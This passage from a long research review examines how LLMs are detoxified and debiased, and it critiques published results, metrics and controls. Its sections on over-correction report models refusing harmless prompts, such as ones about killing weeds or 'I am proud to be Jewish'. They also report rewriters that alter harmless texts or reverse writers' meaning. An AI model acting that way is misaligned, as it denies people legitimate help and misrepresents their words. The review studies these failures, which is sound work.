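In a second experiment, most of the benefit disappeared when the prompts came from a different dataset. Zhang and colleagues took the Llama 3.2 3B model trained on its ToxiGen pairs and had it continue prompts from ParaDetox. Training reduced the toxic share of its continuations from 9.2% to 7.3%, or by a fifth, compared with three quarters on ToxiGen prompts.

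The self-made pairs' other advantage is in the training settings. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the self-made pairs for two epochs, but on ParaDetox for only one, at a tenth of the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of training steps gives the rough measure used earlier to compare SR_LLM with MBIAS. By that measure, training on the self-made pairs could move the weights about 26 times as far as training on ParaDetox, and five times as far as training on the DetoxLLM data. The weaker results for the two older datasets may therefore be partly due to weaker training.

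Llama 3 8B allows a better comparison, because training on the self-made pairs used the lowest learning rate and a single epoch, while training on ParaDetox could move the weights more than twice as far. Even so, 21.5% of continuations were toxic after training on the self-made pairs, compared with 30.1% for ParaDetox and 28.0% for the DetoxLLM data. The training settings therefore can't explain the whole advantage, although the shared source still might.

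The researchers also don't specify how they turned the older datasets into training examples, including the loss and what prompt, if any, came before each text. The self-made pairs, which keep their original prompts, have exactly the same format as the test.

#### Fluency and general ability

A model can lower its toxicity score by writing gibberish, so researchers usually report perplexity as well. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

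perplexity = exp[ −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier text) ]

*T* is the number of tokens. The four-token example earlier had an average loss of 0.60, so its perplexity is e^0.60, or about 1.8. This is the uncertainty of choosing between about 1.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower values usually mean more predictable, fluent text.

For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 1.85 to 4.44 after training on the self-made pairs. Training on ParaDetox and the DetoxLLM data raised it by about as much, to 4.57 and 4.31. Zhang and colleagues regard values below 5 as a sign of good quality. The original 1.85 is suspiciously low and may reflect repetition, which is easy to predict. In one continuation they print, the untuned model calls the same group "savage" three times in a few lines, so some of the increase could be an improvement.

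The models largely kept their general ability after training on their own pairs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.5% before training and 47.6% after training on its own pairs. It scored 46.1% after training on ParaDetox and 45.9% after training on the DetoxLLM data. Qwen rose from 60.5% to 63.2% with its own pairs and fell to about 58% with either of the other datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one model lost a percentage point and another gained one.

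Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training improves recognition of hate. On 10,000 tweets from Implicit Hate, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 75.7% to 84.0%. But its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hateful tweet above a randomly chosen harmless one, rose only from 0.689 to 0.709. The ranking hardly improved, so most of the gain in accuracy probably came from a better cut-off between the two classes rather than a better ability to tell them apart.

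The toxicity results have a similar weakness, because Perspective has trouble detecting calmly worded prejudice. Training on the self-made pairs clearly made continuations less overtly abusive, but these scores don't measure how many stereotypes remained.

### Training on safe sentences in one language

Beniwal and colleagues tested whether detoxification in one language carries over to others, using the simplest training format, the safe texts alone. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on 300 safe sentences in a single language, drawn from the pairs in multilingual ParaDetox. They gave every copy the instruction "Complete the sentence", followed by a toxic or harmless sentence, in all seven languages.

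Their tables subtract the score after training from the score before, so a positive change means less toxicity. The table below instead gives the resulting scores for one model, aya-expanse-8B. Toxicity is the average Perspective score out of 100.

| Training language | Toxic halves of the training pairs | Held-out toxic sentences | Harmless sentences | Perplexity, harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
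| None | 23.05 | 23.32 | 10.47 | 35.01 |
| Spanish | 12.64 | 12.72 | 11.67 | 122.96 |
| German | 13.74 | 13.60 | 14.65 | 23.99 |
| Arabic | 20.71 | 19.71 | 15.11 | 29.61 |
| Russian | 22.59 | 21.72 | 11.94 | 35.10 |
| English | 25.02 | 26.21 | 21.03 | 41.06 |
| Chinese | 31.26 | 33.40 | 23.67 | 32.87 |
| Hindi | 32.62 | 31.17 | 22.66 | 35.28 |

Spanish sentences lowered the average toxicity by 10.41 points, from 23.05 to 12.64. English sentences raised it by 1.97 and Hindi sentences by 9.57. The researchers trained on the safe halves of the pairs, and the first column shows results for the toxic halves. Results for the held-out sentences are similar, so memorising the training pairs does not explain the changes.

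The Spanish result looks worse when fluency is considered. Beniwal and colleagues calculated perplexity with the fine-tuned models themselves. After Spanish training, perplexity on harmless sentences more than tripled, which suggests general damage to the model. Higher perplexity on toxic text could be a good sign, since a detoxified model should assign abusive text a lower probability. The German result is more convincing, because German training lowered toxicity by nearly as much and also lowered perplexity.

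Fine-tuning on any of the seven languages made the model's completions of harmless sentences more toxic, and English roughly doubled the toxicity score. Beniwal and colleagues suspect that the models learned a mapping between toxic and neutral text. A simpler explanation is that the model picked up the style of its training data. The safe halves of ParaDetox are internet comments with the swearing removed, and they are often still irritable. Aya-expanse-8B had already learned to write like a polite assistant. Twenty epochs on a few hundred of these comments could teach it to write like someone arguing online, which would make its completions of harmless prompts more toxic.

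Beniwal and colleagues attribute successful transfer to similar scripts and to how much of each language was in a model's pretraining data. English fits this explanation badly, because it shares an alphabet with Spanish and German and makes up a large part of most pretraining data, yet it didn't help. Their text gives a reduction of 2.34 points for English, but their table lists that figure under Arabic. The column headings for individual test languages also include Amharic, which wasn't among the seven languages, and omit Chinese, so only the averages are safe to use.

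The results from the other models are inconclusive. Training on Spanish also worked best for aya-23-8B and BLOOM-7B1, while training on English changed their scores by less than a point. On mT5-large, every training language lowered toxicity by 14 to 15 points, from 24.51. These similar drops suggest that the cause was something common to all seven rounds of fine-tuning. The model may have just learned to produce ordinary sentences.

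#### Transfer with DPO

Detoxification training in English does transfer to other languages when it also includes toxic text to avoid. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models with DPO on English preference pairs only, and the models' continuations became much less toxic in many other languages. The models included versions of BLOOM and Aya-23, the same families in which training on safe English sentences alone had almost no effect.

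Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) compared the training methods in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. Supervised fine-tuning on carefully chosen harmless text reduced bias, but only DPO was effective against toxicity. Both effects transferred from English to other languages, more so to those well represented in pretraining. However, the models often became worse at writing in the non-English languages.

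The losses described earlier would explain why DPO reduces toxicity more, since only DPO trains the model on the toxic text as an example to avoid. Comparing the three studies is only suggestive because they used different data and tests, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found the same difference within a single study.

### What DPO changes inside a model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the weights of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, to see how DPO makes it less toxic. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds vectors to a running total that determines the next word. The researchers found that some of these vectors push the total towards obscenities and insults.

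DPO left those vectors almost unchanged. It made many small adjustments elsewhere, which shifted the model's internal activity away from the region where the toxic vectors switch on. When the researchers made the vectors easier to activate again, the toxic output came back, which suggests that DPO teaches a model to bypass its toxic vectors.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) later found that only a minor part of the improvement came from toxic vectors becoming less active. Most of it came from small changes spread over many neurons. Some of these neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and others pushed against it.

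The two accounts disagree about how training reduces toxicity, but in both, it leaves most of the model's original mechanisms intact. This would help explain why fine-tuned models can become toxic again after further training. It doesn't show that the model has learned only a style, because the same kind of change could also reduce real harm. The researchers located toxicity with a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, so they mainly traced rude language. Calmly worded prejudice, like that in ToxiGen, may involve different mechanisms.

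### StereoSet and SR_LLM

*StereoSet* is a common test for bias. Its intrasentence task gives the model a sentence with a gap and three ways to fill it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", which matches a stereotype, "determined", which goes against it, and "fish", which makes no sense. The test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so the model doesn't write freely. But it isn't rewriting a given text either, so of the main SR_LLM results, those on StereoSet come closest to measuring the model's own tendencies.

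The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible option to the meaningless one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and 50 is neutral. The combined score, ICAT, is

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always chooses the stereotype or always chooses its opposite scores 0.

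The formula reproduces Raza and colleagues' combined scores for Flan-T5, a smaller baseline model, when applied to the LMS and SS values they report. It doesn't reproduce their combined scores for SR_LLM, or most of those for the prompted Llama 3.2.

| | SS, prompted Llama 3.2 | SS, SR_LLM | ICAT, prompted: printed | ICAT, prompted: recomputed | ICAT, SR_LLM: printed | ICAT, SR_LLM: recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
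| Gender | 59.18 | 54.47 | 61.29 | 73.6 | 76.98 | 82.9 |
| Profession | 56.19 | 62.10 | 68.58 | 79.1 | 74.12 | 69.7 |
| Race | 66.78 | 52.76 | 60.65 | 60.6 | 74.13 | 88.3 |
| Religion | 62.92 | 62.23 | 69.48 | 67.7 | 77.24 | 71.0 |

For gender, SR_LLM's language modeling score of 91.05 and stereotype score of 54.47 give a combined score of 82.9, so the printed 76.98 is too low. The score for race improves even more. But for profession, recalculating reverses the comparison with the prompted model. SR_LLM's stereotype score was 62.10, further from the neutral 50 than the prompted model's 56.19, and its combined score should be about nine points lower than the prompted model's, although the printed one is higher.

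If the LMS and SS values are right, tuning reduced stereotyping a lot for race, somewhat for gender and hardly at all for religion, but increased it for profession. This is surprising for a model trained to correct stereotypes of every kind. The training pairs may contain more about race and gender than about jobs, which would be easy to check. The scores may also be noisy, since they appear to come from a single trained model.

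The comparison also has no neutral baseline, because the prompted Llama was given two demonstrations before each test item, and demonstrations, like fine-tuning, can shift a model's preferences. Testing the same Llama without demonstrations would show how much the demonstrations and the fine-tuning each contributed.

### Fine-tuning on anything can change toxicity and bias

Even a fair comparison with the original model can mislead, because fine-tuning on any data changes how a model writes. A drop in toxicity or bias after training on safe text may therefore have little to do with the text being safe.

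Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. They took ordinary text, removed strong gender stereotypes and added sentences to balance mentions of men and women. They then fine-tuned three models on the debiased text with LoRA. As a second baseline, they fine-tuned copies of the models on a similar amount of the original text.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the score on RedditBias, where 0 means no measured bias, went from −4.75 before training to −1.41 or −1.55 after training on debiased text, depending on the method of balancing. Taken alone, this looks like a major success. But after training on the original text the score was −1.16, which is better than either. For the version that reached −1.41, the change divides as follows:

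| | Change towards 0 |
|---|---|
| Training on the original text | 3.59 |
| Removing the bias from that text | −0.25 |
| Total | 3.34 |

All the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on the original text also gave better results than fine-tuning on the debiased text on two of the three other standard bias tests. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 60% to about 54% with either kind of text.

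Debiasing did have an effect on a more specific test. Görge and colleagues had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" 2,000 times and counted how many completions described men and how many described women. On their scale, 0 means an equal split. For jobs usually associated with men, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.29 in favour of men before training. It scored 0.30 after training on the original text and 0.03 after training on the better version of the debiased text. But for jobs usually associated with women, the debiased text increased the imbalance from 0.21 to 0.24.

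The researchers had added female versions of sentences about men, but not the reverse. The model apparently learned to mention women more often, whatever the job, rather than to stop guessing gender from occupation. An average over all the sentences would have hidden this.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make a model more toxic. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six chat models for one epoch on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They tested the models on 2,400 prompts, nearly half of them chosen for being severely toxic. The share of toxic outputs rose from 4.1% to 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.1% to 8.8% for Google's Gemma 2B. Only Llama 2 7B showed no credible change.

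Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced measured bias in one study and increased toxicity in the other. Because its effect is hard to predict, comparing a detoxified model only with the original could exaggerate or hide the benefit of the pairs. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B stays at 4.1% after detoxification training. The training would seem to have achieved nothing, but going by Hawkins and colleagues' figures, it might have prevented a rise of three percentage points.

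Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Beniwal and colleagues report such a control. The self-made pairs did much better than ParaDetox and the DetoxLLM data, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain their full effect. But it might explain the effect of the ParaDetox pairs, which lowered Qwen's toxic share by only 3.5 points.

### Seeds, benchmarks and judges

Some differences between models are just noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Llama 3.2 1B models trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

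The nine-point gap is bigger than many differences that researchers interpret. For example, on Llama 3.1 8B, self-made pairs beat the DetoxLLM data by 5.3 points. With 4,000 test prompts, the random choice of prompts adds an uncertainty of only about one point either way, but that margin doesn't account for variation between training runs. Toxicity in continuations may well vary less between seeds than compliance with unsafe requests does, but confirming this would require repeated runs.

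Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the Dolly questions instead of the human-written ones, and its safety declined far less. They conclude that the damage comes mostly from unfamiliar content or formatting in the training data. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why self-made pairs preserve general ability, and it may also explain part of those pairs' advantage in reducing toxicity. Training on ParaDetox and the DetoxLLM data could have detoxified the models while also disrupting their existing safety training.

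The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems and tested it on several sets of unsafe prompts. By the end of training, it gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set and more on another. The same judge, Llama Guard 3, scored both sets.

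Judges can also label nonsense as harmful. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a small Qwen model answered many unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these harmless answers unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49%. Perspective would probably make the opposite error and rate garbled text as non-toxic, because it contains few recognisable insults. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, which would reveal either error.

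### A controlled test

A good experiment needs a control model trained in the same way on data that lacks only the detoxification. The effect of the pairs is then

(toxicity after control training) − (toxicity after training on the pairs).

The right control depends on the training format. If the model trains only on safe texts, the control is an equal amount of undetoxified text from the same source. For supervised rewriting, researchers could use pairs with an unrelated edit, such as corrected grammar. For DPO, they could keep the same pairs but randomly choose which text in each pair is preferred. The model would then train on the same sentences, but training would not consistently favor any difference between the two texts.

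Both models should get the same learning rate and number of steps, and several seeds each. This is practical for small models. At SR_LLM's 50 minutes per run, five runs on the pairs and five on control data would take a little over eight hours.

The test prompts should include harmless ones, where Beniwal and colleagues found the damage, prompts from a source not used to make the pairs, and ordinary requests. A good request would be Raza and colleagues' opening example, a description of a successful CEO. Researchers could ask each model for this description several hundred times and count how often the CEO is a man. This measure requires no toxicity classifier and is hard to improve by changing only the tone.

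## Checking what the rewriting loses

A rewrite can remove toxicity and bias but still misrepresent what the writer said. In one MBIAS training pair, "Migrants tend to send most of their earnings back home" becomes "Migrants contribute to economic diversity." The original may be false, but readers could check it against remittance figures. The replacement is too vague to check and doesn't mention money sent home. Raza and colleagues present the pair as an example of "effectively preserving the original intent".

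### Four kinds of change

A rewrite can soften the writer's tone, drop a claim, reverse a claim or invent a new one. The MBIAS and SR_LLM papers contain examples of all four.

| Change | Original | Rewrite | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened tone | Pete Kelly, a politician, "is a useless sack of crap" | He "is not contributing effectively to the Senate" | MBIAS output |
| Dropped claim | A start-up wants a developer who can "work long hours" | It wants one who can "thrive in a fast-paced environment" | SR_LLM example for job adverts |
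| Reversed claim | "I hate it when people speak Spanish in America. Speak English!" | "It's important to respect linguistic diversity in America." | SR_LLM annotated pair |
| Invented claim | The US has "a seven-year-old as its President" | The US has "a young leader" | MBIAS output |

The rewrite about Kelly removes the contempt but keeps the criticism, which is the goal of detoxification. The rewritten job advert omits a fact that applicants need, although the model was instructed not to alter the job's requirements. In the Spanish example, the rewrite has the writer defending the people they attacked in the original.

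The president example is the strangest. The writer was calling the president childish, but MBIAS rewrote the insult as a statement about age. The original goes on to say that nobody cares what the US thinks any more. The rewrite changes this to "some people may not take their opinions seriously", which suggests that people discount young leaders, an age stereotype the original didn't contain. It then adds a sentence about the importance of focusing on emerging superpowers.

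Automatic similarity scores often miss such changes. Counting claims works better. A reader lists the claims in both texts and calculates two fractions:

claims kept = original claims that survive / all claims in the original

claims supported = rewrite claims that the original supports / all claims in the rewrite

Softening the tone leaves both the share of original claims kept and the share of rewritten claims supported at 1. Dropping a claim lowers the first, inventing one lowers the second, and reversing one lowers both. In the president example, the original has two claims (the president is childish, and nobody cares what the US thinks) and the rewrite has three. If "some people may not take their opinions seriously" counts as a weaker version of "nobody cares", the rewrite keeps 1/2 of the original's claims, and the original supports 1/3 of the rewrite's.

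Some sentences are harmful because of what they claim, and counting claims doesn't settle how to handle them. No safe sentence means the same as "Women just aren't good at science." A rewriter could attribute the view to other people, contradict it, or leave it alone and flag it for a moderator. Contradicting it probably gives the best toxicity score, but makes the writer appear to hold the opposite view.

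A rewrite that changes the writer's meaning can be dangerous. The SR_LLM annotation guidelines include a text that calls violent actions "fully justified", and suggest replacing it with a recommendation of "peaceful protest and dialogue". If a website published the replacement under the writer's name, moderators would have no sign that the writer had advocated violence.

### Rewriting confused with answering

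In the SR_LLM instruction, Raza and colleagues rewrite a complaint about a film as a reply thanking the reviewer for the feedback, which treats a negative opinion as a harm. The instruction requires the model to keep the original intent and to avoid negative sentiments. No rewrite of a bad review can do both, because the review's intent is negative, so the complaint should be left as it is.

The output also changes the speaker from the reviewer to an assistant, who addresses the reviewer as "you". If a website posted the output in place of the original, the reviewer would seem to be thanking somebody else for a review that the site no longer shows.

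The same confusion appears in the paper's list of safety prompts. One entry, filed under negative sentiment, reads "I'm feeling overwhelmed by negative thoughts and self-doubt." The model responds by suggesting things like exercising and seeking support from friends or professionals. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but a rewriter that classifies the sentence as unsafe could replace a plea for help with something cheerful.

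At least one trained version of the model replied to a statement instead of rewriting it. This version was prefix-tuned, meaning that it learned a short added prefix while the original weights stayed fixed. When asked to neutralise the claim that successful tech entrepreneurs are usually young men, it began "I'm sorry for any unintentional bias in the previous statement". A simple script can catch many such replies by flagging rewrites that apologise, thank the writer or address a "you" who was not in the original.

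### The human ratings

Raza and colleagues had three evaluators rate 200 MBIAS outputs from 1 to 5 on criteria including neutrality, respectfulness, length and content retention (how well the core message survives). Raza and colleagues conclude that the model shows "great performance", but they print scores for only six outputs. They give no averages for the full 200, no measure of agreement between the evaluators and no ratings of untuned Mistral. They ran the evaluation partly to check GPT-4's scores, but they don't report how often the evaluators and GPT-4 agreed.

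The six published outputs cast doubt on the content retention ratings. The rewrite of "Women just aren't good at science" received 4.9, although it nearly reverses the original by saying that women "may face challenges" in science and have made significant contributions. The rewrite about Kelly, a fair paraphrase that preserves its criticism, received 4.4. The "young leader" rewrite received 4.3.

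Length is easier to check, because anyone can count words. The sentence about women in science grew from 6 words to 26, and the evaluators still gave it 4.0 out of 5 for staying about the same length.

Some of the published scores are also hard to explain. If three people each give a whole number from 1 to 5, the only possible averages from 4 up are 4, 4.33, 4.67 and 5. A score of 4.3 fits, but 4.4, 4.8 and 4.9 don't. The evaluators may have given fractional scores, or the published scores may have been calculated another way.

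Five members of the SR_LLM research team rated 100 examples in what the paper calls a "rapid, blind assessment", although the accompanying table gives averages from three annotators. The main version of the model scored 4.99 out of 5 for language understanding, which the researchers define as keeping the original text's meaning and accuracy. But its rewrite of the entrepreneur claim says that such people come from diverse backgrounds, "encompassing all genders and ages", and leaves out the original's point about who *usually* succeeds.

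These scores are probably generous partly because evaluators who approve of a sentence tend to rate it highly on everything. ParaDetox reduced this risk by having separate groups of workers judge meaning and toxicity. A better test of MBIAS would also ask evaluators to list the original's claims before they see the rewrite. Researchers could include some rewrites that deliberately reverse the original's meaning, and discard ratings from anyone who rates those highly for preserving it.

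### Over-correction

Rewriting also damages some texts that needed no change. MBIAS rewrote "Flagrant corruption is sickening" as a statement that corruption is a serious issue that "can be detrimental to society". In the SR_LLM trial on job adverts, reviewers found that the model had altered acronyms and technical terms. It also sometimes wrongly treated job titles such as "unicorn designer" as biased language.

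Raza and colleagues write that SR_LLM leaves harmless statements such as "Wasting water is harmful" unchanged, and that it preserves knowledge in more than 85% of harmless cases. This figure is hard to assess because none of their results tables separates harmless inputs from the rest. At 85%, about one harmless text in seven would still lose some information. The direct test is to run a few hundred harmless texts through the rewriter and count how many change meaning.

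#### Refusing harmless requests

Chatbots often over-correct by refusing. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how over-correction grows with the amount of safety training. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 100 to 2,000 unsafe instructions paired with safe responses, most of which were refusals.

Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the models much less harmful. But with 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled unsafe ones. The questions included "Where can I shoot a photo?" and others about killing time or killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to lexical overfitting, in which a model responds to a word such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

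The problem did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. The same model's accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000 of them. A researcher who checked only general ability would have concluded that the extra safety training did no harm.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the experiment on newer models with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. This amount of safety data was within the range that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones.

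Lu and colleagues explain why both kinds of refusal rise together. When a model trains on refusing a toxic prompt *x*, its probability of refusing another prompt *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity, *K*:

change in *p*(refusal | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

*K* compares how training on each of the two prompts would change the model's weights. If both prompts push the weights in much the same direction, learning to refuse one also teaches the model to refuse the other. The researchers found that *K* was high between toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training. Early in training, the effect reached even ordinary prompts, and the smallest model's probability of refusing them rose to about 10%.

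The same reasoning should apply to rewrite pairs. If a model trains only on texts that need changing, it will also change harmless texts that look similar. Including pairs in which the safe version is identical to the original should counteract this.

#### Newer models

Over-refusal varies enormously between models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on several benchmarks. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that sound unsafe:

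| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). Qwen did well on both, and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. A model can therefore be safe without over-refusing, although adding refusals to a given model's training can still increase over-refusal.

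These are small or older models, and the strongest current ones seem to have much less of a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" on sensitive topics. Separate classifiers still block some harmless uses of Fable 5.1, particularly in cybersecurity. The trade-off hasn't disappeared. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

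*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) finds that small models refuse more harmless requests when the prompt invokes legal authority, even though that context should make them less cautious. A court that wanted to use a small local model to summarise or rewrite abusive messages in evidence could run into this problem.

### Harm to dialect speakers

Over-correction affects some writers more than others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, none of which used rewrite pairs. One method fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments, much like training on safe texts alone. Two steered each word, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second language model. The last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

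The researchers tested the models on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Because the content matched, any difference should mostly reflect the dialect. Detoxification raised perplexity on both sets, but much more on African American English. GPT-2's perplexity on the African American English tweets was about three times as high as on the White-aligned versions before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest setting of one steering method.

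Crowd workers saw the same pattern in the models' writing. Xu and colleagues gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had workers compare its continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but their continuations of African American English were consistently worse in fluency, style and, most of all, relevance to the topic.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels in the Jigsaw toxicity data. Crowd workers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in text labelled toxic. A method that learns from those labels makes the dialect and mentions of minorities less likely, along with abuse.

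A toxicity classifier's errors can carry over into rewrite datasets. ParaDetox selected toxic sentences with a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, and its workers often replaced slang with standard English. If the classifier wrongly selected a harmless sentence in African American English and a worker standardised it, the resulting pair would train a model to treat the dialect as toxic. The overall toxicity scores don't show how often this happened.

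Al Hasan and Biswas found a related problem in newer models, although they tested mentions of identity, not dialect. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to "I am proud to be Jewish" on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

The matched tweets would make a good test for a rewriter, which should leave both versions alone. The measure is

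*p*(rewritten | harmless African American English) − *p*(rewritten | harmless White-aligned English).

A gap well above zero would mean that the rewriter corrects the dialect itself. Speakers would then have to avoid their dialect to keep the rewriter from changing their words.

### The case for and against rewriting people's words

Raza and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that modifying what users write raises ethical questions. They say they want to respect copyright, trust and users' autonomy, but give little detail on how.

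The best argument for rewriting is that the usual alternative is deletion. Abuse drives people out of discussions, and a softened comment could let the target stay without silencing the person who wrote it. Some edits also lose no information. In one SR_LLM job example, "He will lead the project" becomes "This role leads the project", which only removes an assumption about gender. Reviewers' average ratings of the job adverts for inclusivity and clarity rose from 3.6 to 4.2 after rewriting.

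Readers hold people responsible for what appears under their names. Reversing a comment's meaning is worse than deleting the comment, because it attributes to the writer an opinion they don't hold. Invented claims are nearly as bad, since the writer may have to defend something a model made up.

Political criticism is especially likely to lose meaning when rewritten, because it is often rude and its force is part of the message. Five of the six published MBIAS outputs concern public figures or corruption, and the model weakened the criticism in all five. For example, it turned a comment that Cardinal Burke "needs to retire to a quiet corner" into advice to consider "finding a peaceful place to live". Softening one comment does little harm, but a platform that applied the model to every comment would make the public look less angry with its leaders than it is.

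Accuracy matters most where readers rely on the text as a record. Raza and colleagues suggest using SR_LLM in journalism, but a newspaper that ran quotations through it could misreport what its sources said. An editor could reasonably use it on the newspaper's own prose, where a journalist can check each change against the facts.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the writer approves the change. If a website suggests a milder version before someone posts, the writer can reject a reversed claim or a clumsy euphemism, so the message can become more civil and still be the writer's own. The ParaDetox project page proposes softening messages before other users see them, which could mean either suggesting a change or making it silently. Silent replacement is much harder to defend, even when only the tone is meant to change, because models such as MBIAS can't reliably change tone without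 also changing meaning.

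## Testing whether the model learned safety or only a style

A model that produces polite, harmless rewrites may have learned to recognise and remove harm, or it may have learned to write like the annotators whenever its input resembles the training data. Either way, it would score well on held-out pairs, because harmful content and the familiar input style always occur together there. Researchers have to vary content and style separately to find out which the model learned.

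### A test with four cells

An evaluator can write a harmful claim, such as "millennials don't understand real work", in two forms. The first copies the training data, with the usual instruction to rewrite followed by an irritable social media post. The second is a form absent from the training data, such as a paragraph of a consultant's report or a speech in a play. The evaluator then writes a harmless claim in the same two forms, such as "many millennials rent their homes", which is still harmless in an irritable post.

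| Test item | If the model learned safety | If it learned only a style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, training style | Removes the harm | Removes the harm |
| Harmful, another style | Removes the harm | Leaves the harm in |
| Harmless, training style | Leaves the text alone | Alters the text |
| Harmless, another style | Leaves the text alone | Leaves the text alone |

A model that learned safety and one that learned just a style should behave differently only on harmful content in an unfamiliar style and harmless content in the training style. Most published rewriting scores come from harmful content in the training style, where both models should succeed.

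Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of a model's outputs for harmful items are toxic before training, whichever style the items use. After training, the figure is 10% in the familiar style and 36% in the unfamiliar one. The gap between the two improvements is

(40 − 10) − (40 − 36) = 30 − 4 = 26 percentage points.

Only 4 points of the 30-point drop in toxicity carried over to the new style. If toxicity in the unfamiliar style had fallen to 12%, the gap between the styles would be 2 points, and we could reasonably say the model had learned something about harm. Real models will probably fall between these two cases, so reporting the size of the gap is more useful than concluding that a model learned either safety or style.

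If each of the four percentages is based on 500 separate texts, the sampling error in the gap is about 8 points either way. With 100 texts each, it is about 18 points, which makes a gap of 26 points less convincing. Neither figure includes variation between training runs.

The starting rates also matter. If only 8% of outputs in the unfamiliar style are toxic before fine-tuning, that rate can't fall by 30 points. Proportional reductions are then a better comparison, since falls from 40% to 10% and from 8% to 2% both remove three quarters of the toxic outputs.

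The harmless items also help distinguish overfitting to style from differences in difficulty. A model might do badly in an unfamiliar style just because a speech in a play is harder to rewrite than a tweet. But if it also alters 45% of harmless texts in the training style and only 7% in the other, difficulty can't explain the gap, because the model is making more needless changes in the style it was trained on.

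People should label at least some outputs in every cell, because Perspective API tends to miss calmly worded prejudice. It might find little toxicity in the consultant's report either before or after training, and the gap would then reflect the classifier more than the model.

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, which did use rewrite pairs, allows a rough version of this calculation. Training on their self-made pairs cut the toxic share of Llama 3.2 3B's continuations by 25.7 points on ToxiGen prompts, the source of the pairs, and by 1.9 points on ParaDetox prompts, a gap of 23.8 points. Few of the ParaDetox continuations were toxic to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the proportional reductions, which were three quarters on ToxiGen and a fifth on ParaDetox. Overfitting to style could explain this difference, but so could subject, because the two sets of prompts differ in both.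 The model may have learned about prejudice against ToxiGen's 13 groups, which would do little to prevent the kind of personal insults found on Reddit.

### Four more tests

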